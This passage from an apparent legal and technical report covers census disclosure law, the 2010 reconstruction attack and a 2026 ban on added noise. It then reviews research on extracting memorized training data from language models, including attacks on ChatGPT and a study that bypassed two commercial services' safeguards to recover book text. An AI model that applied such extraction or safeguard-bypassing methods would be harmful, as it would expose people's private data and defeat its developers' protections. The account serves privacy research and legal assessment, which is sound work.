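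The regulator has the best claim to set a default, as long as experts can depart from it. For example, HHS could presume that the risk is very small if all of a hospital's releases in a year have a combined ε of at most 1 per patient. A hospital that wanted a higher value would need an expert to justify it in writing, with evidence from attacks. A court could review that justification if HHS took action against the hospital. HIPAA already combines a fixed list with expert judgement in a similar way.

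## The United States census and the ban on added noise

The U.S. Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census after its researchers concluded that the older methods no longer kept answers confidential. The Bureau chose the value of ε itself because Title 13 did not specify one. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned differential privacy, although the confidentiality rules in Title 13 had not changed.

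### What *Baldrige v. Shapiro* settled

Section 9 of Title 13 bans publishing identifiable data, and section 8(b) lets the Secretary of Commerce release statistics only if they do not disclose "the information reported by, or on behalf of, any particular respondent".

The leading case on both provisions is the Supreme Court's *Baldrige v. Shapiro* (1982). Essex County in New Jersey and the city of Denver believed the 1980 census had wrongly counted occupied homes as vacant, and they wanted the Bureau's address lists to check. They argued the law protected only the identity of the people who had answered. A trial court had ordered the Bureau to give Denver its list without names, for use by city employees sworn to secrecy. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled against both. It held that Congress had protected the "information" and "data" themselves, so a list of vacant addresses was confidential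 even without names. It also held that the Bureau had no discretion to release protected data for a good cause.

Congress had strengthened the rule before. According to Anderson and Seltzer, the Supreme Court declined in 1961 to protect copies of census questionnaires that companies kept in their own files, and Congress effectively overturned the decision a year later.

*Baldrige* implies that publishing a table can break the law if it reveals what somebody reported, even if the reader already knew the person's name and address. It also implies that the Bureau can't give up a respondent's confidentiality to make a table more accurate. But the case concerned raw lists, so the justices did not have to decide when a published total discloses an answer, or how sure of that answer a reader has to be.

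Statistical agencies traditionally relied on plausible deniability, the view that a table protects people as long as there is some doubt about whether a particular person's answers are behind a particular figure. Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), all Bureau employees or contractors when they did the research, reject this view in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*. They prefer differential privacy's comparison of releases with and without a person's answers. *Baldrige* is compatible with either view.

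### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

In 2010 the Bureau protected its tables mainly by swapping, or exchanging the locations of some households before counting. It then published more than 150 billion statistics, many of them for single census blocks. About 6.2 million blocks had residents, with an average of about 50 each. The Bureau was much stricter with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample that omitted names and identified no area with fewer than 100,000 people. Treating tables more leniently was reasonable only if nobody could reconstruct individual records from them.

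Abowd and colleagues tried to reconstruct the individual records from 34 of the 180 sets of tables. Every figure in a table is a count of unknown records, so the tables form a large system of equations with whole-number solutions. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, is small enough to solve by hand. One table shows that its only resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic, so combining them gives a description that no single table contains. For larger blocks, they used optimisation software to search for a set of records that fitted all the tables.

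In 70% of the populated blocks, which had 97 million residents, only one set of records fits the tables when ages are grouped into 38 bands. An attacker can confirm this without confidential data. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of the records rebuilt from the tables can differ from the swapped file used to produce those tables. When Abowd and colleagues compared the rebuilt records with people's actual answers, 91.9% matched in block, sex, age band, race and ethnicity, but only 46.6% did when exact age was included.

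These results answer much of an earlier objection. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would assign different identities to the records. That can't be true of the 97 million people whose blocks have only one solution. The objection is stronger for exact ages, where the tables often allow several possibilities.

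The rebuilt file did not meet the Bureau's rules for releasing individual records, since it covered everyone and placed each person on a block. Abowd and colleagues conclude that either the Bureau could have published the original records or its tables revealed too much. This is a good argument that the rules were inconsistent, but it does not prove that the 2010 tables violated section 9, because the Bureau's rules for individual records may have been stricter than the statute.

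### The attack and the random guess

The rebuilt records had no names, so Abowd and colleagues matched them to databases that did. They looked for people with the same block, sex and age, and copied the race and ethnicity from the rebuilt record to the named one. They then checked the result against each person's actual census answers.

They tested two attackers. The first used databases that the Bureau had bought from four companies around 2010, and made 166 million matches, 68 million of them correct. The second had names, locations, sexes and ages as accurate as the census itself, and was right about 208.5 million people, or 75.5% of those whose records were complete enough to use. In an earlier version of the experiment, according to Muralidhar, the figure was 179 million people, about 58% of the population.

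The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that these totals had no baseline. Many neighbours have the same race and ethnicity, so an attacker can often be right by chance. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (Francis, 2022) describes their simulation of a random reconstruction, which did about as well as the Bureau's. Francis ran a similar test on real 2010 data and called it a "non-attack" because it only draws the kind of statistical inference that a census is meant to allow.

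In their reply, Abowd and colleagues compared the attack with two ways of guessing. One assigns everyone the most common race and ethnicity on the block. The other picks a race and ethnicity at random, in proportion to each group's share of the block's population. The table shows how often each method was right.

| Target and attacker's data | Rebuilt records | Most common answer | Proportional guess |
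|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial data | 41.2% | 45.9% | 39.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality data | 77.9% | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Most exposed people, commercial data | 95.4% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| Most exposed people, census-quality data | 95.2% | 2.5% | 20.2% |

The first two rows support the critics. With commercial data, guessing the most common answer beats the attack, so the national totals are weak evidence about confidentiality. The last two rows cover people who live on a block with only one solution, differ from the block's majority in race or ethnicity, and are the only person there of their sex and age band. When the attack finds a match for one of these people, it is right about 95% of the time, whereas both guesses usually fail. If that person had not answered the census, the attacker would have had no record to match.

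The reply is convincing on this point, because section 9 protects "any particular" individual and not the average one. With census-quality data, the group had about 3.4 million members, and the attack matched 2.4 million of them. An attacker can also tell from public tables which people are exposed and therefore which matches to trust. But the experiment revealed only race and ethnicity, and only to someone who already knew a person's address, sex and age. Abowd and colleagues expect the same approach to work for more sensitive facts, such as whether a child is adopted or a couple is in a same-sex marriage, but they did not test this.

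### The 2020 system and its ε

For 2020, the Bureau added random noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. It then adjusted the noisy counts so that none were negative and the blocks in each county added up to the county's total. It converted the adjusted counts into artificial records and calculated the published tables from them. State populations, which determine how many seats each state has in the House of Representatives, stayed exact, so the added noise did not protect them.

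The Bureau set ε at 17.14 for the redistricting tables about people and 2.47 for those about housing, or 19.61 in total, with a δ of one in ten billion. Later tables from the same census added to these values. An ε of 17.14 lets an attacker's odds rise by a factor of up to about 28 million, so an attacker who was 1% sure of something about a resident could become more than 99.99% sure. A judge relying only on the theorem would have little reason to think the tables met section 9.

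Abowd and colleagues produced better evidence by repeating the attack. They ran the 2020 system on the 2010 answers and rebuilt the records from its tables. For the most exposed group, the attacker with census-quality data found 671,000 matches, down from 2.4 million, and 21.8% of them were correct, hardly better than the proportional guess. An expert under HIPAA might use this kind of test to defend a large ε, although a better attack might recover more.

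The Bureau also needed a method that kept the tables useful for drawing voting districts. The attacker was right 97.4% of the time when 5% of households were swapped, and 77.9% of the time when 50% were swapped. Swapping 50% also made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did. In the blog post *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, Desfontaines says that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than any other method that stopped the attack. By his account, the formal guarantee was a secondary benefit.

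### Two lawsuits that left the question open

Alabama and three of its residents, including a member of Congress, sued the Department of Commerce in March 2021. Title 13 requires the Bureau to give the states population figures for redistricting, and Alabama argued that deliberately altered figures did not meet this duty. In June 2021 a three-judge court rejected the challenge to differential privacy without deciding whether Title 13 requires or permits noise. The Bureau had not yet released the figures, so any harm to the plaintiffs was still speculative. Alabama later dropped the case.

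A second suit began in Florida in September 2025. The plaintiffs are Representative Byron Donalds, two Florida political groups and some of the groups' officers. Their complaint challenged both differential privacy and imputation, which the Bureau uses to fill in people it believes exist but could not reach, for example when nobody at an occupied address responds. Imputation changes how many people the census counts, whereas the noise added in 2020 changed the counts the Bureau published below state level. The Supreme Court had already upheld a limited use of imputation in *Utah v. Evans* (2002).

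The plaintiffs lost in the district court on July 7, 2026, and appealed directly to the Supreme Court three days later. The Department of Justice's *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm* presents two questions: whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge imputation, and whether they sued too late. Neither question concerns differential privacy. If the justices affirm on either ground, they will not need to decide what section 9 requires of a published table.

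A claim about noise would also be hard to make for anyone who complains that a state received too few House seats, because the state totals contained no added noise. A challenge to district boundaries within a state would have a better basis, since the noise did affect the population figures used to draw them.

### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce order, known as DAO 216-26, took effect on June 4, 2026. It applies to the statistical products of the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which produces the country's GDP figures. It distinguishes three categories of protection:

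- Coarsening reduces the level of detail, for example by rounding, grouping or giving ranges. It is the preferred category for every product.
- Suppression withholds certain values. Staff may use it only as a last resort, when the law prohibits coarsening or when coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.
- Noise infusion modifies a dataset by adding random values to certain entries. Staff may not use it for any product.

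The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy*, last revised in August 2026, treats both swapping and synthetic data as noise, although swapping moves real answers around and does not add random values, as a narrower definition of noise infusion would require. The ban therefore also covers swapping, the main method used to protect the census tables of 1990, 2000 and 2010.

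The order also excludes every differentially private table whose figures depend on people's answers, because differential privacy requires randomness. Suppose a program rounds counts to the nearest ten, and one person's answer raises a block's count from 14 to 15. The chance that the program prints 20 rises from zero to 100%, and differential privacy doesn't allow that change at any value of ε.

Under another clause, nobody may interpret the policy to conflict with a statute. Before publishing each product, the directors of the two agencies must also evaluate with the Department's lawyers which laws apply to it. The clause on statutes would usually not permit added noise, even when coarsening fails to protect people, because section 9 restricts what the Bureau may publish and seldom requires it to publish anything. If coarsening is not enough, the Bureau can obey both the order and the statute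 by withholding the figures.

The Census Bureau describes the effects on its main products as follows:

| Product | Effect |
|---|---|
| 2030 census | Sample data for public comment in mid-2027, before the Bureau settles on a method |
| American Community Survey, a large yearly household survey | Gradual change, complete by 2029 |
| Most economic indicators | None, because they already rely on suppression |
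| Quarterly Financial Report | Return to suppression |
| County Business Patterns, on local employers | Search for an alternative to noise |
| Employment data based on state insurance records | Noise continues where agreements with states require it, until the parties revise them |

Products that the Bureau has already published, including the 2020 census, stay as they are. Although the Bureau can't add noise to its official tables, its employees may still use noise in journal articles and working papers if they add a disclaimer that the views are their own.

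### The argument about accuracy

The Department argues that public statistics should above all be accurate and objective. The Bureau adds that noise had raised concerns that its figures were less accurate and trustworthy. According to Brookings' *What's the noise?*, supporters consider coarsening more transparent and easier to understand. A reader knows what "10 to 19 people" means but can't tell how far a noisy 14 is from the true count without knowing how the noise works.

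A reader commenting on a blog post against the order pointed out that the 2020 tables show 17 Native Americans in Kiryas Joel, a New York village with a large Hasidic Jewish population. The reader doubted the figure but could not tell whether it came from noise, mistaken answers or 17 actual residents. This is a fair complaint about a small count. Swapping also introduced errors, but they were less visible, which Desfontaines thinks explains part of the anger about 2020.

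The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) gives the Department its most direct support. It was about to start adding noise when the order appeared. It used grouping and rounding instead, which it says allow it to publish more data. In its statement, the BEA doesn't compare this with what it could have published with noise.

The Association of Public Data Users' *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) disputes that the order will make data more accurate. It might not, because rounding a count to the nearest ten changes it by 2.5 on average, whereas Laplace noise with ε = 1 changes it by 1 on average. But if ten tables about the same people have to share that ε, the average error from noise rises to 10, and rounding is more accurate.

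The strongest criticism is *An American privacy emergency*, a July 2026 post by Dwork, co-signed by Abowd and five others. Several of the signers helped to develop differential privacy or the 2020 system, so they have a professional stake in the dispute. They argue that the order will produce less useful statistics, weaker protection or both, and that it is politically motivated. As evidence, they cite the Center for Renewing America, a group founded by the White House budget director, which had complained that differential privacy would make it "impossible to ascertain the status of individuals" even with a citizenship question. That complaint is in effect an objection to section 9, since any lawful method has to prevent readers from learning a particular person's answer. It does not show the Department's own motive.

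### The brewery example

Dwork and her co-signers extend an example by Nathan Goldschlag, an economist formerly at the Census Bureau who co-wrote the reconstruction study. If a county has only one brewery, an exact count of brewery workers reveals the size of that firm's workforce. If it has two, each owner can subtract their own workers from the count and learn the competitor's number. If the Bureau withholds the count to protect the firms, anyone considering opening a brewery there has to decide without it.

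Combining breweries with similar firms, the obvious remedy, does not always protect their data. Suppose two beer companies in the town of North Bend, a brewery and a bottler, employ 52 people in total. If the brewery reports 40 employees in its public filings, anyone can work out that the bottler employs 12. The grouped total has then disclosed a particular establishment's data, which section 9 prohibits.

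Combining several groups can reveal the same number without public filings. In the version by Dwork and her co-signers, South Bend also has one brewery and one bottler. The North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottler are publicly owned. The Bureau publishes totals for each town, for each kind of business and for publicly owned companies, and every total covers two firms. The post gives no figures, but these would fit:

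| Published total | Workers |
|---|---|
| North Bend | 52 |
| South Bend | 55 |
| Brewing | 65 |
| Bottling | 42 |
| Publicly owned | 70 |

Adding the brewing total to the publicly owned total gives 135, which counts the North Bend brewery twice and each South Bend firm once. Subtracting the South Bend total of 55 leaves 80, so the North Bend brewery employs half that number, 40 people. Further subtraction gives 12 employees at the North Bend bottler, 25 at the South Bend brewery and 30 at the South Bend bottler. The totals together therefore reveal all four numbers, even though each grouping looks safe alone.

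Noise would prevent the exact calculation, but a formal guarantee with the firm as the privacy unit, as section 9 requires, would need a lot of it. If no firm has more than 50 workers, one firm could change the five totals by up to 150 altogether, because two of the firms appear in three totals each. With ε = 1 for the whole table, Laplace noise would have an average size of 150, more than twice the largest total.

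The example is therefore a good argument against exact grouped totals but a weaker one for differential privacy in very small industries. Since 2002 the Bureau has used a less formal kind of noise to protect its Quarterly Workforce Indicators. It distorts each employer's figures before adding them up, so a firm with 40 workers might be counted as having 43. The order also bans this method.

Rounding would offer some protection. If the Bureau rounded all five totals to the nearest ten, the same calculation would show only that the North Bend brewery has between 33 and 46 workers. The wording of section 9 does not make clear whether this range identifies the firm's data. Publishing more rounded totals could narrow the range, and rounding has no parameter like ε with which the Bureau could measure how much protection remains.

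### Whether coarsening alone can satisfy Title 13

Coarsening can satisfy Title 13 if the Bureau publishes few enough details. In the brewery example, it could release only the county's total of 107 beer workers. A reader would then have to know the sizes of three firms to calculate the fourth. But the Bureau would have to leave out the figures for each town and each kind of business, which a prospective brewery owner needs.

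For data about people, the 2010 experiment shows that grouping answers by block and age band does not protect confidentiality well enough when the Bureau publishes thousands of overlapping counts. The Bureau would have to use larger areas, broader categories or far fewer tables. One possible benchmark is its rule that individual records can be released only for areas with at least 100,000 people, but many places are much smaller. APDU notes that 33 Kansas counties have fewer than 4,000 people each. Local officials who need more detail might have to apply for access to a secure research centre, which is expensive and slow for a rural county.

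Abowd and colleagues applied suppression rules adapted from the 1980 census to the 2010 data and found that the rules would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. The tables would still have had no provable defence against reconstruction, because the rules did not hide the other cells that a reader could use to calculate the missing ones.

The order could conflict most directly with other law over redistricting. Title 13 requires the Bureau to produce population figures for redistricting, so it cannot withhold everything. States combine blocks to draw districts with nearly equal populations. To comply with the Voting Rights Act, they also need to know the race and ethnicity of residents in small areas. Wang (2026) reported in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* that the order may reduce the data available for redistricting.

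The Bureau might publish exact block populations and give race and ethnicity only for larger areas. That would stop the attack on the most exposed people, but it would make it harder to check whether a district divides a minority community. If the states were legally entitled to more detail than coarser figures could safely provide, the clause that makes the ban yield to statutes would matter. The Department's lawyers would have to decide whether Title 13 required noise or whether coarser figures could satisfy the duty to supply redistricting data.

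In October, Hardy (2026) reported in *Counted* that the White House budget office was reviewing plans to add a citizenship question to the 2030 census, count noncitizens as nonresidents and reverse recent standards for collecting race and ethnicity data. Less detail about race would leave the Bureau with fewer small groups to protect. But disclosing a respondent's citizenship could do much more harm than disclosing most of the facts in the 2010 experiment. If the Bureau published exact counts of noncitizens by block, age and sex, an attacker could use the same equations to identify them.

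## What extraction from language models shows

Nobody had a theorem about how much the 2010 census tables revealed, so Abowd and colleagues attacked the tables and counted the people they could expose. Researchers assess most large language models in a similar way. A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, to fit an enormous collection of text. Developers could use differential privacy to limit the influence of any one document. But Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues explain in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2020) that this slows training and often reduces accuracy, and that the leading models of the time did not use it.

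Suppose a hospital trains a model on its patients' notes without a formal privacy guarantee and gives outside researchers access. The hospital can't prove that nobody will obtain a patient's diagnosis from the model, but it can measure how often attacks succeed. The value of that measurement as legal evidence depends on how the hospital defines success and what it compares the result with.

### Three definitions of extraction

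Memorization means that a model's parameters store particular training examples in a way that allows them to be reproduced. Extraction means recovering those examples from the model's outputs or parameters. Every genuine extraction is evidence of memorization, but a model may also memorize text that nobody manages to extract.

In discoverable extraction, the most common measure, researchers give the model the true beginning of a training text and check whether it reproduces what follows. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) calls a text s extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contains some k-token text p followed directly by s, and the model produces exactly s when it receives p and always picks the most likely next token. Researchers usually supply 50 tokens and check the next 50, which is about 37 words.

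This test assumes that the attacker already has part of the original, and someone who has the first half of Alice's notes may already know her diagnosis. Another measure, extractable memorization, doesn't require this assumption. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) quotes a definition of it that covers training data an attacker can efficiently obtain "without prior knowledge of the training dataset". This is closer to the position of a stranger using a chatbot, but the result depends on how well the attacker searches.

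Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore propose a probabilistic version of the first measure. A text is (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent tries from its true beginning have a chance of at least p of reproducing the rest at least once. If a single try succeeds with probability q, all n tries fail with probability (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one success is

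1 − (1 − q)^n

The probability q is the product of the probabilities of the individual tokens. Even if the model gives each of 50 correct tokens a probability of 90%, q is only about 0.5%. If q is 0.1%, then 1,000 tries produce one success on average, but the chance of at least one is about 63%, because some sets of 1,000 tries contain several successes and others contain none.

| Chance of success per try | At least one success in 1,000 tries | At least one success in 100,000 tries | Tries needed for a 95% chance |
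|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99.996% | Almost certain | 299 |
| 0.1% | 63% | Almost certain | About 3,000 |
| One in a million | 0.1% | 9.5% | About 3 million |

### How many tries a law would count

Hayes and colleagues deliberately recommend no values for n and p. A developer might accept easy extraction of a stock phrase but not of a phone number. A regulator could start from Recital 26 of the GDPR, which refers to the cost and time of identification. If a try costs a tenth of a cent, 1,000 tries cost a dollar and 100,000 cost $100. Neither looks like the disproportionate effort that would let an organisation disregard a means of identification. FERPA might lead to a smaller n, since a "reasonable person in the school community" probably wouldn't ask a chatbot the same question 1,000 times.

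Whether a model passes an extraction test can depend on n, the number of tries allowed. Hayes and colleagues tested Pythia 2.8B, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on 10,000 emails from the energy company Enron that were in its training data. Always picking the most likely token extracted 1.3% of the emails, while sampling with unlimited tries could extract up to 9.04%. Matching the 1.3% rate with near certainty (p = 99.9%) took more than 169 sampling tries per email. The single-try rate therefore understates what an attacker who samples many times could extract, and overstates what a casual user would extract in a few tries.

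Counting only one attacker's attempts also leaves out accidental disclosure. If a million people each ask a question that has a 0.1% chance of producing Alice's notes, about 1,000 of them will see the notes without meaning to. Accidental identification counts under the EDPB's draft, so a hospital with a popular public chatbot would have to consider the combined risk from all users' questions.

An attacker still has to recognise the right answer. Someone who receives 999 false diagnoses and one true one has learned little about Alice unless they can tell which is true. Hayes and colleagues compare the n outputs to an anonymity set, a group whose members an attacker can't tell apart, like the rows that match Alice's in a k-anonymous table. They point out that attackers can often check phone and credit card numbers elsewhere. A diagnosis is usually harder to check, so 1,000 tries may be a serious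 threat to a card number but a minor one to a diagnosis.

The number of tries needed to extract a text also depends on the technique. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, search systematically for the likeliest continuations instead of sampling at random. This takes about as much computation as 20 random tries, whereas estimating the risk reliably by sampling can take about 100,000. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, such a search can often recover a text almost word for word on the first attempt, even if a random try has only a 0.1% chance of producing it. The search requires control over how the model picks tokens, which commercial services rarely give their users. Anyone can have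 that control over an open-weight model, whose parameters can be downloaded. A legal limit set only as a number of tries could therefore fail to rule out an easy attack.

### Early extraction from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues showed that a large language model can memorize individual documents even if, on average, it predicts new text almost as well as its training text. In 2020 many people assumed that this similar performance ruled out memorization. The researchers generated a large amount of text with OpenAI's GPT-2, which had learned from 40 gigabytes of web pages, and selected 1,800 passages that looked memorized. OpenAI helped them confirm that more than 600 came word for word from the training data. One passage gave a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number.

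Carlini and colleagues also introduced the term k-eidetic memorization for text that can be extracted from a model and appears in at most k training documents. A small k is more worrying because the text is more likely to be specific to one person. Some of the extracted texts appeared in only one document. The contact details were already public as part of a software project, but Carlini and colleagues argue, following Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, that a model can still violate privacy by repeating such details in an unrelated setting.

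The 600 passages were about 0.00000015% of GPT-2's training data. Two years later, Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, with the true beginnings of texts from its training data and found that it had memorized at least 1% of that data. Much of the difference came from the test, since the earlier attackers had to find memorized text without seeing the training data. In a sample that deliberately included many repeated texts, the share that could be extracted rose by 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. The share was also higher for texts with more copies in the training data, and it rose from 33% to 65% when the prompt contained 450 tokens of the original instead of 50.

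Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, attacked ChatGPT. Additional training had made the model behave like an assistant and seldom repeat text it was trained on. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different training examples, the longest over 4,000 characters. Their attack made the model emit training data 150 times as often as in normal use, so the additional training had mostly hidden the memorized text without removing it.

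More than 93% of the examples appeared only once. Extraction like this would suit a data broker who wants anybody's details, but it would be of little use to a neighbour who wants Alice's. The two-cent price therefore applies only to the broker, but a law that protects each person has to consider both attackers.

### Whole books

Copyright lawsuits have prompted much of the recent work on extraction. A novel is not personal data, but its length allows a much more detailed test than a phone number does. In a 2025 study, Cooper and colleagues tested 14 open-weight models on 200 books. They moved through each book about ten characters at a time and calculated the chance that the model would produce the next 50 tokens.

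Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized almost all of George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, but on average only about 0.6% of the passages sampled from the collection that contained them. Passages the model would complete at least half the time covered 43% of the Harry Potter book, and passages it would complete at least one time in 100 covered 91%. Cooper and colleagues generated a nearly perfect copy of the whole book starting from its first few words. For *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors suing Meta, coverage was below 0.4%.

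A model that reveals almost nothing on average may still have memorized one patient's entire history, so reporting an average extraction rate would not meet the EDPB's requirement to consider every person.

Commercial services add safeguards, such as filters and training to refuse certain requests. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four services in August and September 2025. They got each model to continue a book from a short opening passage, after bypassing the safeguards of two of the services. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In the most successful runs, they recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of their attempts on other books recovered 10% or less.

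These figures can't be used to rank the companies because the settings differed. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so the 4% measures how much text got past its safeguards, not how much of the book its parameters contain. The books were also unusually easy to extract because copies and quotations are all over the web. Alice's notes are not such easy targets unless the hospital's own files repeat them.

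### Memorized or guessed

A model can produce a true statement about Alice without having memorized anything about her. Suppose someone asks the hospital's model for the diagnoses of 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have diabetes, and the model answers "diabetes" every time. About 100 answers will be correct and will look like leaks. The model would be correct just as often for 1,000 similar people whose notes it had never seen.

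Contact details are often guessable too. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested three models on email addresses and phone numbers from web pages in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each item, the largest model reproduced about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. But the preceding text revealed about 90% of a recovered email address on average, compared with 50% of an address the model missed. Many of the recovered phone numbers followed a nearly identical number, such as a fax number.

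When Luo and colleagues excluded the cases with strong clues, the success rate fell almost to zero. When they supplied only a person's name and similar details, about 80% of the email addresses that the models got right closely followed the person's name and were at common public domains, particularly Gmail. The researchers conclude that earlier studies overestimated the risk. Their best evidence is that the models also completed details they had never seen when the clues were strong. But excluding the cases with strong clues also removes any addresses that the models had memorized and could also have guessed. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and Luo and colleagues did not test data added by later training, so the result provides little evidence about the risk when a hospital trains a newer model on patient notes.

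*Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (2026), which tested the Pythia models, is more pessimistic. It warns that a malicious person can obtain personal information without a complex attack. Both conclusions can be true if the details that are easy to obtain are also easy to guess. How a stranger got Alice's address matters under the EDPB's inference test, which is based on whether a conclusion depends on the released data, though it may make little difference to her.

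Repeated text causes a different problem, because extracting it does not show which copy the model learned from. Cooper and colleagues ran their book test on Phi 4, a model whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. Phi 4 still completed parts of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but only where the book quotes well-known texts, including the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The model had almost certainly memorized those passages from other sources. Likewise, if a newspaper has reported Alice's illness, extracting her diagnosis would not prove that it came from the hospital.

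A model that repeats a sentence from the attacker's prompt has not revealed that the sentence was in its training data. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) finds a subtler version of this problem in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a study that reported extracting up to 85–90% of some books. The researchers gave the models detailed summaries of short excerpts, generated about 100 times as much text as each book contained, and counted every match of five or more words. The summaries often contained phrases from the book. The researchers discarded five-word overlaps with the summaries but did not run a comparison on books the models had never seen.

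Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine. He published his criticism because current and prospective plaintiffs had asked him about citing the study in court. He has co-written several of the studies that use the stricter 50-token standard, so he is hardly neutral, but anyone can check that a model could produce a five-word phrase such as "two cups on the table" without having memorized it.

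### The comparison that separates them

Running the same attack on comparable text that the model has never seen shows how much of the result could come from guessing. Carlini and colleagues did a simple version of this in 2022 by giving the beginnings of the same texts to two models of similar size. The model trained on those texts completed 40% of them, while GPT-2, which was trained on different data, completed about 6%, so guessing could explain only a small part of the first model's result.

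Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) turn this comparison into a statistical test in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages that were in the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model, and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. When they asked for the next ten tokens, the model was exactly right for 7.5% of the older passages and about 1.8% of the newer ones. Roughly a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore no better than guesses. When they asked for 50 tokens, the model completed 0.74% of the older passages and only one newer passage, which repeated text from the training data.

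A hospital could apply the test to Alice. Before training, it withholds the notes of 99 randomly chosen patients. After training, it gives the model the beginning of Alice's notes and of each withheld patient's notes, and scores each patient by the probability the model assigns to the true continuation. If the model had not memorized Alice's notes, her score would be equally likely to have any rank among the 100. The hospital can therefore treat a top score as evidence of memorization, with at most a 1% risk of a false alarm.

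That risk applies to each patient tested, so if the hospital tested 10,000 patients whose notes the model had not memorized, it would expect about 100 false alarms. The test also assumes that the 99 patients are comparable to Alice. If they all came from another department, her score might be high only because her notes contain more standard phrases.

Memorized text can still be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code* with one of his later novels and found evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorized 68.5% of the earlier book. With 100,000 tries per passage, an attacker would have a 95% chance of recovering passages that cover only 12.3% of it. The least likely memorized passages had about a 10⁻²⁷ chance of being recovered per try. Even at 10⁻²¹, an attacker making 1,000 tries a second would need nearly seven times the age of the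 universe to have a 95% chance of success. Cooper and colleagues propose reserving the term "extractable memorization" for text that scores too high for guesswork and can be extracted in a realistic number of tries. A lawyer applying "reasonably likely" would probably welcome the second condition, as long as the number of tries reflects the best available technique.

### Medical notes

Medical notes contain a lot of standard wording, so a model's output may match a note exactly and reveal nothing about the patient. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) finds that templates and other general text can inflate estimates of memorization. But most of what the models reproduced from sections on a patient's history was both medically revealing and specific to one person.

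Doctors often copy passages from one note into the next. Among the memorized passages that were both revealing and specific to a patient, 37.5% appeared in several of that patient's notes, and this repetition probably made memorization more likely. A differential privacy guarantee for each note would therefore overstate how well a patient whose history is repeated across notes is protected, as the clinic's guarantee for each visit did.

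Many hospitals would start with an existing model and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own data. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning did not consistently increase the number of personal details that attackers could extract from models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The larger models already revealed more of these details before fine-tuning, which the study interprets as a sign of greater capacity to memorize. They could also be better at guessing, because a model can't have memorized a hospital's notes before seeing them. The hospital should therefore run the same attack before and after fine-tuning and compare the results. It should also test every language its patients use, since extraction rates varied clearly across the study's seven languages.

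### Membership inference at scale

Membership inference tests only whether a record was in the training data. That alone can be sensitive, for example when the data is a register of addiction patients. In the strongest attacks, the attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. This is similar to the comparison in differential privacy, but it takes a great deal of computation for large models.

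Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with between 10 million and one billion parameters. They report the probability that the attack ranks a random member of the training data above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the attack never scored above 0.7, and it scored 0.553 on the largest model. Repeating the data made the attack more effective. Training a small model twice on half the data, instead of once on all of it, raised the score from 0.620 to 0.744. Luo and colleagues' attacks on texts with personal details, which needed less computation, scored between 0.5 and 0.6.

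These scores are encouraging for a developer, but they are averages. Suppose an attack identifies 1% of the members with certainty and guesses about everyone else. It would score only 0.505 but would expose 100 patients in a training set of 10,000. Hayes and colleagues also found no correlation between success at membership inference and success at extraction, so a hospital can't substitute one test for the other.

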